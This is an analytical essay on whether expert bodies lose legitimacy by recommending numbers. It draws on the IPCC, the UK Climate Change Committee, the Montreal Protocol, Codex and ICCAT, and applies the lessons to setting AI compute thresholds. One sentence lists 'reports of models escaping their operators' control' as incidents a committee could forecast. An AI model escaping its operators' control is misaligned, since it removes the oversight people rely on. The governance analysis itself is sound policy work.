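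Bremer and Wagner interviewed nine IPCC contributors between October 2024 and January 2025. They tended to agree that the rule against prescribing made the panel's work more legitimate. They also found the rule frustrating, because it kept them from saying what governments should do even when the findings seemed to show it clearly. Some had once expected strong evidence to lead to action almost automatically, but after decades of rising emissions they were less sure that evidence was enough.

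Bremer and Wagner call this an "identity crisis", though they admit that it would be a stretch to infer a widespread one. Their sample of nine was small and leaned towards senior men from richer countries. Five worked on physical science and only two on cutting emissions, where the rule causes the most trouble. Still, the nine had long experience of the panel, and four had contributed to all six assessments. Their testimony is decent evidence that insiders believe step 4, but weaker evidence that it is true, because authors don't decide whether governments endorse a report.

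The IPCC authors Gundersen interviewed applied their ideal of value-free science even to their own public statements on political issues. This is stricter than Skea's view that scientists are free to recommend policies outside the panel.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Scientists' fears on this point have had little evidence behind them. *Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who advocate, says in its introduction that the strong feelings on both sides rest more on assumption and anecdote than on research. A few experiments have tried to measure the harm from advocacy.

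In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. They randomly assigned which post each person saw. Some posts discussed policy options, while others urged people to act or recommended a specific policy. A co-author describes the design in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, published in The Conversation.

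Wilson lost credibility in only one version, in which he supported building nuclear power plants, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. The team concluded in 2017 that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. But the result comes from one post by one invented man, and dividing the sample among several versions would have made a small loss of trust hard to detect. A ban on large training runs is also specific and disputed, so supporting one may be more like supporting nuclear plants than making a general call to act.

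*Values in environmental research* reports two further experiments, which suggest that scientists who state their values openly may lose credibility. The effect seemed to depend on whether the public shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion went against them, and whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy. Openness about values is often a sensible policy for an expert body, but these results suggest that it carries some risk to the body's credibility.

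The best evidence about an institution concerns the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment with about 3,900 people in the main analysis. Learning of the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and, by much less, their trust in American scientists generally.

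| Rating of American scientists | Change among Trump supporters (95% confidence interval) | Change among Biden supporters (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| How well informed they are | −0.13 (−0.23 to −0.03) | +0.05 (−0.02 to +0.11) |
| How unbiased they are | −0.16 (−0.26 to −0.06) | +0.02 (−0.05 to +0.08) |

The changes are regression coefficients. Both estimates for Biden supporters are compatible with no effect, so the journal lost trust among its opponents without clearly gaining any for scientists among its allies. That outcome would be bad for any body that needs legitimacy, because legitimacy requires acceptance by people who dislike its conclusions. But endorsing a candidate is much more partisan than recommending an emissions cut or a compute threshold, so the experiment probably overstates how much trust a body would lose by recommending a policy.

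Survey results are more encouraging. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a 2025 study of 71,922 people, found that in most of the countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to take a greater part in society and policymaking. The study warns, however, that distrust among even a small minority may affect how governments use evidence. *There is not one public*, a 2026 paper on Americans' views of scientists, cites earlier research in which people supported more scientific influence on policy when they thought scientists were acting in the public interest.

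### What the trust studies can show about an institution

These studies suggest that experts can make a recommendation without losing all credibility. Americans, at least, seem to tolerate a fair amount of advocacy, and much of the world's public says it wants scientists involved in policy.

The experiments show much less about the IPCC. Its endorsement comes from government delegates, whom none of the experiments tested. A delegate may personally trust climate scientists and still have instructions to block a sentence about coal. The consensus rule also gives a dissenting minority far more power than it would have in a survey, where researchers can report that most people approved.

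An institution's recommendation also involves more people than an individual's. Readers can attribute Dave Wilson's support for nuclear power to him alone, but if the IPCC supported it, hundreds of authors and nearly 200 governments would appear to agree, including Germany, which has closed its nuclear plants. Some of them would have to object publicly to avoid being taken for supporters.

A scientist's credibility depends on the opinion of colleagues as well as the public. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt a scientist's objectivity. Surveys of the public measure only public trust. The IPCC relies on volunteers, so it could suffer badly if researchers came to see its reports as campaigning and stopped contributing, even if the public didn't mind.

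### The IPCC and expert bodies in general

The four-step argument is probably right about the IPCC today. The panel needs agreement among governments with opposed interests, and recommendations would turn its approval sessions into treaty negotiations. But the evidence is mostly indirect, and the panel's history suggests that its legitimacy depends at least as much on participation and careful work as on not prescribing.

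The argument does not extend to every expert body, because it depends on the IPCC's mandate, which has never included choosing climate policy for governments. If the IPCC began to do so, a member could complain that it had exceeded that mandate, however good the advice was. Shareholders would similarly be alarmed if an auditor used the annual accounts to recommend a merger, but not if a consultant hired to advise on mergers recommended one. A body whose mandate is to recommend a number would breach that mandate by refusing to name one.

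For the argument to cover all expert bodies, governments would have to accept expert advice only when it leaves every choice to them. Skea's work for the British and Scottish governments casts doubt on that, and other bodies with a mandate to recommend provide a better test. Pearce and Mahony warn that the IPCC model does not transfer easily to other problems, and Hulme (2024) argues in *‘IPCC-envy’* that copying it may not even be desirable. Both warnings should apply to the rule against prescribing as much as to the rest of the model.

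A mandate comes from particular governments, and others may not recognise it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would at first control the council that oversees compute thresholds. Setting a number would clearly be within the council's role under the treaty, but other countries could still object. India objected in 1990 to a panel in which other countries' experts might shape climate policy, and it would have at least as much reason to object to a limit on its own AI companies that Washington and Beijing could change without its consent.

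## Expert bodies that recommend numbers to governments

For decades expert bodies have recommended numbers to governments on carbon emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals, fish catches and drug residues in food. Their records mostly don't show that prescribing numbers reduced their legitimacy, in the sense of acceptance by those who dislike the result. Acceptance did break down over one food standard and, for some years, over tuna quotas, but in both cases most of the damage came from what governments did with the advice.

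### The UK Climate Change Committee

The *Climate Change Act 2008* created the Climate Change Committee to advise on carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the UK's greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods. The Act requires the Committee to recommend a level for each budget, give its reasons and publish the advice. Ministers set the Committee's funding and can tell it what to take into account, but they cannot direct the content of its advice.

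Parliament also set the goal, which is that the UK must cut its net emissions by at least 100% from 1990 levels by 2050, known as net zero. The target was 80% until 2019, when a Conservative government raised it after the Committee recommended net zero. The Committee had some influence over the goal but no power to change it.

The UK could reach net zero by cutting emissions early or by leaving most of the cuts to the 2040s, so the goal doesn't determine the budgets. The later route would put more carbon dioxide into the air. The Act lists factors to consider, including climate science, technology, the economy, the public finances and fuel poverty, but doesn't assign them weights, so the Committee has to decide how much each counts and recommend one number.

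The UK's Climate Change Committee recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below 1990 levels. The limit for 2033 to 2037 is 965 million tonnes, according to MNI's *Climate Committee Urges UK to Cut Emissions by 87% By 2040* (2025). Average yearly emissions would therefore have to fall from 193 million tonnes to 107 million. The Committee's chair, Nigel Topping, told a parliamentary inquiry that the new figure includes international aviation and shipping (*Nigel Topping CMG to Chair of Environmental Audit Committee*).

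The energy secretary must take the advice into account but can propose a different level, in which case section 9 of the Act requires them to publish their reasons. Governments of both main parties have set every budget at essentially the advised level, so nobody knows how well this duty would restrain a minister determined to ignore the Committee. It probably discourages ministers from trying, because their reasons would need to be convincing when compared with the Committee's.

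Governments depart far more often from the Committee's advice on how to meet the budgets. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) gives the Committee's recommendations on diets and airport expansion as examples. The Committee reports on progress every year, and the government has to respond but doesn't have to agree.

On 2 June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, proposed setting the seventh carbon budget at 535 million tonnes, the level the Climate Change Committee had advised. Miliband (2026) cited an impact assessment in which officials compared several levels and preferred the Committee's. In its *Response to the Government's Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026), the Committee welcomed the decision and said the government "must make its own pathway" to the limit.

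The House of Commons approved the budget on 24 June by 329 votes to 93. All 85 Conservatives and all six Reform UK members who voted opposed it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that, the day before, the House of Lords voted 61 to 60 to add an expression of regret that the budget would raise energy prices and shrink British industry. The expression of regret had no legal effect, and Lord Deben, a former chair of the Committee, was the only Conservative to vote against adding it.

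In 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for the Climate Change Act and five voted against it, but in October 2025 the party promised to repeal the Act and abolish the Climate Change Committee. In its briefing *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), the party calls the Committee "unaccountable" and complains that the Act leaves energy policy to the Committee.

In 2006 David Cameron, then Conservative leader, wanted a body that could adjust the targets itself, and the complaint would be strong against such a body. The Labour government refused to give the Committee that power. The complaint still has some merit, because if no government ever departs from an adviser's number, the advice works much like a decision, and voters can't remove the adviser. But the courts have constrained ministers more directly. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the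 sixth budget were unlawful. Parliament had made that budget binding after the Committee recommended it.

The Committee has recommended numbers since 2008, so prescribing alone cannot explain why the Conservatives turned against it 17 years later. The party had changed its view of the goal. It now considers net zero by 2050 impossible without bankrupting the country, so it has no use for advice on how fast to get there. If the Committee had published only conditional statements, it might have annoyed the party less, but it would still have been helping governments pursue a target the party wanted to drop.

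### The Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty's parties set the goal of eliminating those chemicals. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, and the parties then decide whether to tighten the limits.

They can do this through a procedure called adjustment. An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every party without ratification, including any that opposed it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

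Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* bases adjustments on the expert assessments. Countries must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. They must seek consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The adjustment takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies the countries, unless they choose another date, according to the clause reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

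The parties to the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) adjusted it at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to the heading of the consolidated text. In Copenhagen in November 1992, for example, they moved the end of chlorofluorocarbon production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the Copenhagen adjustments were binding on all parties, and they took effect the following September.

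The treaty's parties have never needed the two-thirds rule. In July 2026, two Eastern European countries wanted the same committee seat. According to the UN Environment Programme, an official warned that putting it to a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the treaty's 40 years. The possibility of a vote may be one reason consensus has been so reliable. A country gains less by holding out if it knows the others can outvote it, whereas at the IPCC a single delegation can block a sentence indefinitely.

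#### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, except for exempt uses. A use counts as "critical" if losing it would significantly disrupt a market and growers have no technically and economically feasible substitute.

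A country that wants an exemption nominates a use and an amount in tonnes. A committee of specialists on methyl bromide examines the substitutes and recommends an amount, which may be lower than the request or zero. The parties then decide how much to allow. The committee works under the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which published a separate volume on that year's requests, *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*, in May 2024.

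The parties disagreed sharply over the first requests. The United States asked for about 39% of its 1991 consumption of methyl bromide for 2005, the year its use was supposed to end. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held a special meeting in March 2004. There they allowed the United States 35%, or 8,942 tonnes, but limited new production and imports to 30% and required the rest to come from existing stocks. They later agreed to an additional amount, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2005) authorised about 611 more tonnes that year, all from stocks.

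That brought the American total to about 9,550 tonnes. By 2016 it had fallen to about 235 tonnes, and the United States then stopped requesting critical-use exemptions. It had kept taking part even though it initially received less than it wanted. The exemptions gave growers time to test substitutes, and the specialists could check each year whether the original reason for using the gas still applied.

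In UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8*, on exemptions for 2025, the parties called the experts' reports "science-based, independent and robust" and said all parties should strive to respect them. This wording lets governments allow a different amount, and they have no general duty to explain why.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for allowing more new production than the group thought the parties had agreed to. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the parties' decisions on exemptions were political commitments and not law that American judges could enforce. Congress can avoid this problem by writing a treaty body's decisions into domestic law, but a body that often changes its numbers would have to make sure Congress had done so.

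### The Codex vote on ractopamine

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. The UN's food and health agencies founded it in 1963, and nearly every country is a member. An independent committee of experts assesses the risk from veterinary drugs and recommends maximum residue limits, usually in micrograms of drug per kilogram of meat. Governments then adopt the limits, amend them or leave them undecided.

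Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on more lean meat. The experts began with a study of its effects on the hearts of six healthy men. They judged that a dose of 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect, divided it by a safety factor of 50, and rounded the result down to an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram. For a person weighing 60 kilograms, that is 60 micrograms a day. The recommended limit for muscle was 10 micrograms per kilogram, so that person would have to eat about six kilograms of pork a day at the limit to reach the acceptable intake, counting only the ractopamine itself.

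The safety factor is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, because the experts had to decide how large a margin to allow for differences between people and for the study's small size. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that the study was too weak to support any acceptable intake. China also objected that its people eat pig lungs and other organs that the usual calculation leaves out. The experts examined Chinese data in 2010 and kept their recommendation.

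Governments argued about the limits for several years before adopting the standard by secret ballot in July 2012, with 69 votes for, 67 against and seven abstentions. If one supporter had voted against it, the vote would have tied and the standard would have failed.

The vote settled very little. The European Union, China and Russia kept their bans, and Russia restricted American meat over ractopamine within months. Taiwan, which is not a Codex member, allowed residues in beef at the Codex level a few weeks after the vote, so the standard helped governments that wanted to open their markets. But China's ban mattered more than the Codex standard to large American meat companies, which later stopped using ractopamine in pigs so that they could sell there.

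Codex standards had become much more important in 1995, when the new World Trade Organization (WTO) began to use them in trade disputes. A country that follows a Codex limit is presumed to comply with WTO food safety rules, but it must justify a stricter limit scientifically. This gave governments good reason to fight voluntary standards they might otherwise have ignored.

In 1995, Codex adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The EU kept its ban, lost the trade case that followed, and in 1999 still accepted American and Canadian retaliation worth more than $120 million a year rather than admit the beef. The legal pressure made the standards more expensive to refuse, but it did not make Europeans accept them as legitimate.

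The ractopamine case is the best evidence here for the general claim, since experts recommended a number and half the voting governments opposed it. Yet Codex has adopted thousands of other limits, mostly by consensus, from expert committees that work in much the same way. Governments disagreed about ractopamine partly over the evidence and partly over whether a drug that only makes meat cheaper to produce justifies any risk. Codex allows governments to consider some factors besides the science, but only if they bear on health or fair trade. European consumers' dislike of growth-promoting drugs did not fit easily into either category, and the experts could not have resolved it by recalculating the limit.

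### Fisheries

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit. A common version has a target harvest rate and a trigger level. If the stock is above the trigger, the fleet may take the target percentage. If it is below, the percentage falls in proportion:

catch limit = stock × target rate × (stock ÷ trigger level)

Suppose managers have chosen a target rate of 20% and a trigger of 100,000 tonnes. If scientists estimate the stock at 150,000 tonnes, the catch limit is 30,000. If the estimate falls to 60,000 tonnes, the permitted rate drops to 12% and the limit to 7,200. A 60% fall in the stock therefore cuts the catch limit by 76%, which gives the fish a better chance to recover.

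Scientists estimate the fish stock and test rules in simulations. Managers decide what they want from the fishery and how much risk they will accept. They might require at least a 95% probability that the stock stays above a dangerously low level. The scientists can then recommend a rule that meets this requirement, and everyone knows in advance how the next stock estimate will affect the catch.

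American fisheries law gives the experts more power than this. Since 2006 it has barred the regional councils that manage fisheries from setting a catch limit above the level their scientific committees recommend, though they can set a lower one. On the west coast the scientists estimate how uncertain the overfishing level is, and the council chooses an acceptable probability of exceeding that level, up to 45%. If the best estimate of the level is 10,000 tonnes and the uncertainty is 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, a 45% tolerance gives a limit of about 9,400 tonnes and a 25% tolerance gives about 7,100. The arithmetic is the same as in the invented compute example, but here an official body has stated its tolerance.

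#### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages bluefin tuna on behalf of about 50 governments and the EU. Its founding convention set the goal of keeping stocks large enough to give the maximum sustainable catch. A scientific committee advises on quotas, and the member governments set them. A member can exempt itself from a decision by objecting in time.

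Bluefin is extremely valuable, and for several years governments agreed quotas for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean that were far above the advice.

| Fishing year | Scientists' advice (tonnes) | Agreed quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 15,000 or less | 29,500 |
| 2008 | About 15,000 or less | 28,500 |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 13,500 |

Even these figures understate the problem, because fleets often ignored the quotas. The scientific committee estimated that fleets caught about 61,000 tonnes in 2007, roughly four times the advised amount.

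In 2008 ICCAT's management of the fishery was widely regarded as "an international disgrace", according to an independent panel it had appointed. Monaco then proposed a ban on international trade in bluefin under the treaty on endangered species. The threat of a ban led ICCAT to cut the 2010 quota to within the advised range. A few months later, in March 2010, governments rejected the ban by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions.

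The stock recovered faster than most people had expected. The reduced quotas and stricter inspections helped, as did the luck of an unusually large hatch in 2003. By 2023 the scientists could support a quota of 40,570 tonnes, three times the 2010 figure, and governments adopted it.

The scientists recommended a number every time, and the governments, not the scientists, lost credibility when they exceeded it. A clear recommendation made that failure easy to see. If the committee had only described the state of the stock, ministers could have claimed that 29,500 tonnes was a reasonable reading of the evidence, and campaigners would have found it much harder to prove them wrong.

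In 2022 ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, adopted a formal rule for setting bluefin quotas. Governments specified that the stock should have at least a 60% chance of being healthy and fished sustainably, and no more than a 15% chance of falling below a danger level. Scientists had spent years testing candidate rules against many assumptions about the fish. The governments still had to choose how cautious to be, but they did so for several years at once and before they knew what quota the rule would produce, which leaves less room to fight over each new quota.

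### What the accepted numbers have in common

| Body | Who supplies the goal | Form of the number | Who decides | What happens if the decision-maker refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee | Parliament | Tonnes of emissions over five years | The energy secretary, with Parliament's approval | The minister must publish reasons |
| Montreal Protocol panels | The parties to the treaty | Tonnes of a chemical for each use and year | The parties | They can allow a different amount without giving reasons |
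| Codex expert committees | Member governments | Micrograms of residue per kilogram of food | Member governments | The limit stays undecided, or governments vote |
| ICCAT's scientific committee | The founding convention; governments also set the risk tolerance | Tonnes of fish a year | Member governments | The quota exceeds the published advice |

Agreement on the goal helps explain why some of the four expert bodies' numbers met with more acceptance than others. The bodies' role doesn't explain it, because all four recommend numbers and none makes the final decision. Until recently, Labour and Conservative governments in Britain both wanted to meet the climate target. Parties to the Montreal Protocol wanted to get rid of the chemicals even when they disagreed about the timetable. Tuna-fishing countries were tempted by another year of large catches, but all stood to lose if the fish disappeared.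 By contrast, Codex members never agreed on whether to allow ractopamine in food at all.

Regular review also makes a number easier for the losing side to accept, because a later round can correct a mistake. An American grower who received too little methyl bromide for one season could present better evidence for the next, and fishing fleets that accepted a low quota in 2010 saw it rise as the stock recovered. A Codex standard stays in place until members agree to change it, so the losing side has more reason to resist its adoption.

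These cases are not a random sample, and governments may have abolished less successful advisers before anyone studied them. One check is Australia, where a new government tried to abolish two climate bodies after taking office in 2013. The Climate Commission informed the public about climate science and did not advise on policy, while the Climate Change Authority recommended targets. The government abolished the Commission within two weeks, even though it had stayed out of policy. The Authority survived because it had been created by statute, and the government could not get a bill to abolish it through the Senate.

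### Where AI differs

No government or treaty has yet set a goal for compute thresholds as clear as net zero or the elimination of chlorofluorocarbons. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, Anthropic wants developers to test for catastrophic risks, and Sacks wants any rules to cover only the most advanced companies. An expert committee that recommended a single threshold would have to choose between these aims, and those who lost out would have good reason to call the recommendation political. This resembles the ractopamine dispute much more than the one over methyl bromide.

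An expert body recommending AI compute thresholds would also have few past outcomes to learn from. Fisheries scientists can compare last year's forecast with this year's survey, and the Climate Change Committee can compare a budget with reported emissions. Nobody can check an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI in the same way. Suppose developers have trained 30 models above some threshold and none has caused a catastrophe. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing one, the probability of a clean record would be only about 4%, so the record would be decent evidence against a risk that high. If the chance were 1%, the probability of a clean record would be 74%, and if it were 0.1%, 97%. The record would therefore be little help in telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, although a regulator might well ban the training in one case and allow it in the other. The next model may also be more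 capable than any of the 30, which makes the record an even poorer guide.

A committee could predict smaller incidents that are far more common than catastrophes, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests and reports of models escaping their operators' control, and publish how accurate its predictions were. That would show whether its members were good at forecasting the behaviour of models, but inferring the risk of a catastrophe from smaller incidents would still depend on judgement.

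The third difference is the concentration of computing power. According to the UN panel, the United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If either country refused a recommended threshold, much of the world's most important training could continue above it. When a Codex member rejects a food standard, by contrast, other countries can still apply it to their own food, and the rejection mainly affects trade.

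Concentration can make agreement easier, since fewer governments have to accept the number. The Montreal Protocol was designed with this in mind. It took effect only once at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. A compute agreement might get similar leverage from the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. But both depend heavily on the United States for their security and would find it hard to use that leverage against Washington.

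## Which IPCC procedures work when the output is a number

A threshold-setting body could borrow most of the IPCC's procedures, some with changes, but not the best-known one, line-by-line approval by consensus. That procedure suits a summary because delegates who dislike a sentence can make it vaguer, cut it or leave the detail to the chapters. A cap on training compute has to be a specific number, so delegates setting one don't have those options. If they fail to agree, the old number stays in force and gets looser every year.

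| Procedure | What it does for an assessment | What it would do to a threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments approve the outline | Settles which questions the report answers | Could settle what the threshold is for | Needs change |
| Experts and governments review drafts, and authors reply | Catches errors and shows how authors dealt with objections | Much the same | Survives |
| Governments approve the summary line by line, by consensus | Gives governments a stake in the text | Gives each government a veto over any change | Fails |
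| Authors refuse wording that contradicts the chapters | Keeps the summary accurate | Rules out very few numbers | Needs change |
| Governments accept the chapters without editing them | Keeps the evidence out of the bargaining | Much the same, but cannot rescue a blocked number | Survives |
| Governments record their dissent | Lets a government disagree without stopping the report | Harmless unless the dissenter is exempt | Needs change |

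### The outline and the review

Approving the outline lets governments say what they want to know, but also lets them keep subjects out. In a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Part IV* (2022), Kari De Pryck writes that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" at this stage.

An agreed outline could help more with compute thresholds than it does with climate, because people who argue about compute thresholds mostly want them for different purposes. For example, governments could approve an outline that includes the question of which compute cap would keep the chance of an unsafe automated AI researcher below 5%. They could still dispute the experts' answer, but not on the grounds that the experts had chosen the question.

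The procedure would need two changes. A body that revises its number every year has no time to negotiate a new outline for each revision, so governments should approve one that stays in force. They also shouldn't be able to strike out evidence that bears on the number. A government might want the experts to ignore military training runs, for example, and the cap would then account for only part of the danger.

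Reviewing a number takes much less work than reviewing an IPCC report. The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions drew more than 38,000 comments, and the published log of *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers* alone runs to 310 pages. In one entry, a reviewer complains that the draft overstates the importance of private money and includes too little about what rich countries owe poor ones.

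Under a published review like the IPCC's, a developer who thought a cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop useful medical research could say so and get a written answer that legislators and rival experts could check. MIRI's draft agreement does not require its technical body to explain changes to a threshold, so such a review would be a large improvement.

Two eight-week review rounds would add a tolerable delay of about four months. In that time, efficiency would improve by around 40% if it grows 3x a year, and double if it grows 10x a year. The body could allow for this by calculating the cap for the date it takes effect. It would also have to stop developers who read a draft from rushing to start large runs before the new cap applied, perhaps by covering runs already under way.

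Review does not reliably bring out the most important objections. A government with a veto has little reason to reveal its objection early. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, reports that David Victor, a political scientist and a lead author in 2014, said almost none of the 38,000 comments hinted at the fight that broke out when governments met to approve the summary.

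### The 2014 dispute over income groups

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of Working Group III's report on cutting emissions. The draft grouped countries into four World Bank income categories and charted how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions from industrialised countries had started to level off over the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly (Pidcock, 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*). Governments planned to conclude a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and a rich country could have used the charts there to argue that China should do more.

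Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records that a contact group, a side meeting that tries to settle one disagreement, spent three days on the income categories. The IPCC authors argued that income was a more important determinant of emissions than any other indicator they had assessed. Opponents replied that income alone does not "capture history", and that sorting countries by income at a single date biases the results. Some wanted to use "developed" and "developing" countries instead. The authors objected that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remain low.

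On the last day of consultations the authors offered to drop the word "income" from the section, except in a footnote on methods, and to keep four groups much like the old ones. Several countries still refused. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, told the plenary that the talks had failed and proposed deleting the figures. Delegates removed three figures that used income groups and one that used regions.

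The contact group couldn't agree on replacement text either. The authors thought phrases like "some other countries" added nothing, so the group cut two paragraphs and part of a third. One country then asked to keep references to the chapters where readers could find the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those opposed, and the references were removed too.

The section on international cooperation fared even worse. Robert Stavins, an economist who had co-led its drafting, published a letter of protest to the co-chairs. According to *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014), a contact group began work at about 11 p.m. on the final Friday, had two hours to produce acceptable text, and deleted almost 75% of the section. In some cases, one or two countries were able to get an example removed. Several, perhaps most, of the delegates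 in the room also negotiated in the UN climate talks, so they were approving an assessment of research on their own work.

The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They acknowledged that governments had been unlikely to approve all the findings, but pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the deletions did not affect the chapters. Stavins had also said that the chapters were unaffected, and he blamed the structure of the process, not the delegates.

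Victor and Navroz Dubash, who both helped write the report, drew opposite lessons. Victor and colleagues wrote in *Science* that "a small number of countries can block findings" that many scientists had agreed were robust. Dubash and two other lead authors defended government approval in the same issue. According to SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, they thought that insulating the scientists would make the summary less relevant to policy, and that approval gives governments a sense of ownership that acceptance does not. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and earlier. Victor called this "overly optimistic".

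For an assessment, Dubash's side has the stronger argument. The cuts made the summary less useful, but they didn't make it false, and the income data remained available in the full report. Victor's team also published one of the deleted charts in *Science* three months later. In exchange for the cuts, governments got a text they could all use in negotiations.

### What delegates can do with a disputed number

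Delegates in Berlin also argued about individual figures, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records how they settled several of them.

| Draft | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 of the 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted since 1750 came in the last 40 years | China thought the data too uncertain for "high confidence" | "About half" |
| Fossil fuels caused 80% of emissions growth from 2000 to 2010 | Saudi Arabia and others wanted a longer period | About 78% from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
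| A greenhouse gas concentration of 650 parts per million | Norway and Belgium didn't want it to look like an exact threshold | Delegates added "about" |
| Emissions cuts of 40–70% by 2050 | Several developing countries called the figures prescriptive | The figures stayed, alongside figures for weaker targets |

None of these solutions would produce a working cap. "About half" is true whether the share is 48% or 55%, so China and the authors could both accept it. Norway and Belgium added "about" so that nobody would treat 650 as a threshold. But if a law banned training above "about 10^24 FLOP", a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP wouldn't know whether it was legal.

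Listing alternative numbers works better for an assessment than for a cap. The IPCC came closest to approving a limit in 2013, when its summary on physical science included a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative emissions, and the budget was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered IPCC reports. The approved text gave three budgets for staying below 2 °C. The smallest, about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, gave a better than 66% chance of success, and the largest, about 1,570 billion, a better than 33% chance. Governments could approve all three because they didn't have to choose one, as a body setting a compute threshold must.

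Deleting the number would leave either no cap or the previous one in force. Moving it to the longer report would have the same effect, because developers only have to obey a number that is in the law.

Delegates could still reword the text around the number, and this would probably cause the most trouble. They might keep 10^24 but argue over which operations count towards it, which models are exempt and when it takes effect. Suppose a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main training run. If the definition left out reinforcement learning, that developer could use twice as much compute in total before reaching the limit, and most people outside the room would never notice because the number would stay the same.

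### Two governments and one sentence

Suppose two governments have to approve the sentence "the cap should be 10^24 FLOP". Government A is home to several leading AI companies and wants a cap of 10^26. Government B is more worried about catastrophe and wants 10^23. Both have read the same expert report, and neither thinks the other is lying about the science.

A and B begin with the phrase "the cap". A would prefer "a reference level", which sounds less like a law, but B refuses. A then wants to change "should be" to "could be", while B wants "must be". After an hour they reach the number and make no progress on it.

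If two delegations at the IPCC disagreed about a compute cap, the chair would send them to a contact group. They might come back with wording both could approve, such as "a cap between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP could reduce some risks". That statement may be true, but it wouldn't require any developer to do anything differently.

Suppose the rules require a single number. An obvious compromise is to average the two exponents, which gives 10^24.5, or about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. On the invented danger curve used earlier, where the central estimate of the dangerous level is 10^27, this cap has about a 5% chance of being too high. A can get a higher cap by exaggerating. If A had opened with 10^28, the same compromise would have produced 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which has a 16% chance of being too high. A's bluff would have tripled the risk with no change in the evidence. B can bluff in the other direction, so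 the final number would depend on who bluffed better.

Unlike B, A can also refuse every proposal. If there is no cap yet, A's companies can then train whatever they like. If there is already a cap of 10^24 FLOP, A still does fairly well, because efficiency gains will let a run of that size achieve what takes 10^26 FLOP today, the limit A originally wanted. This takes 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3x a year, or two years at 10x.

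B can veto an increase, but this only makes A wait. B needs A's signature every time, whether to get the cap of 10^23 it wants or just to keep the effect of the current cap from fading.

A frozen cap would still have drawbacks for A. A's companies couldn't use more hardware to train larger models, and efficiency might improve more slowly if nobody could run large experiments. A would probably prefer a cap of 10^26 today to a frozen one at 10^24. But it would much prefer the frozen cap to anything B is likely to offer, so it has little reason to negotiate.

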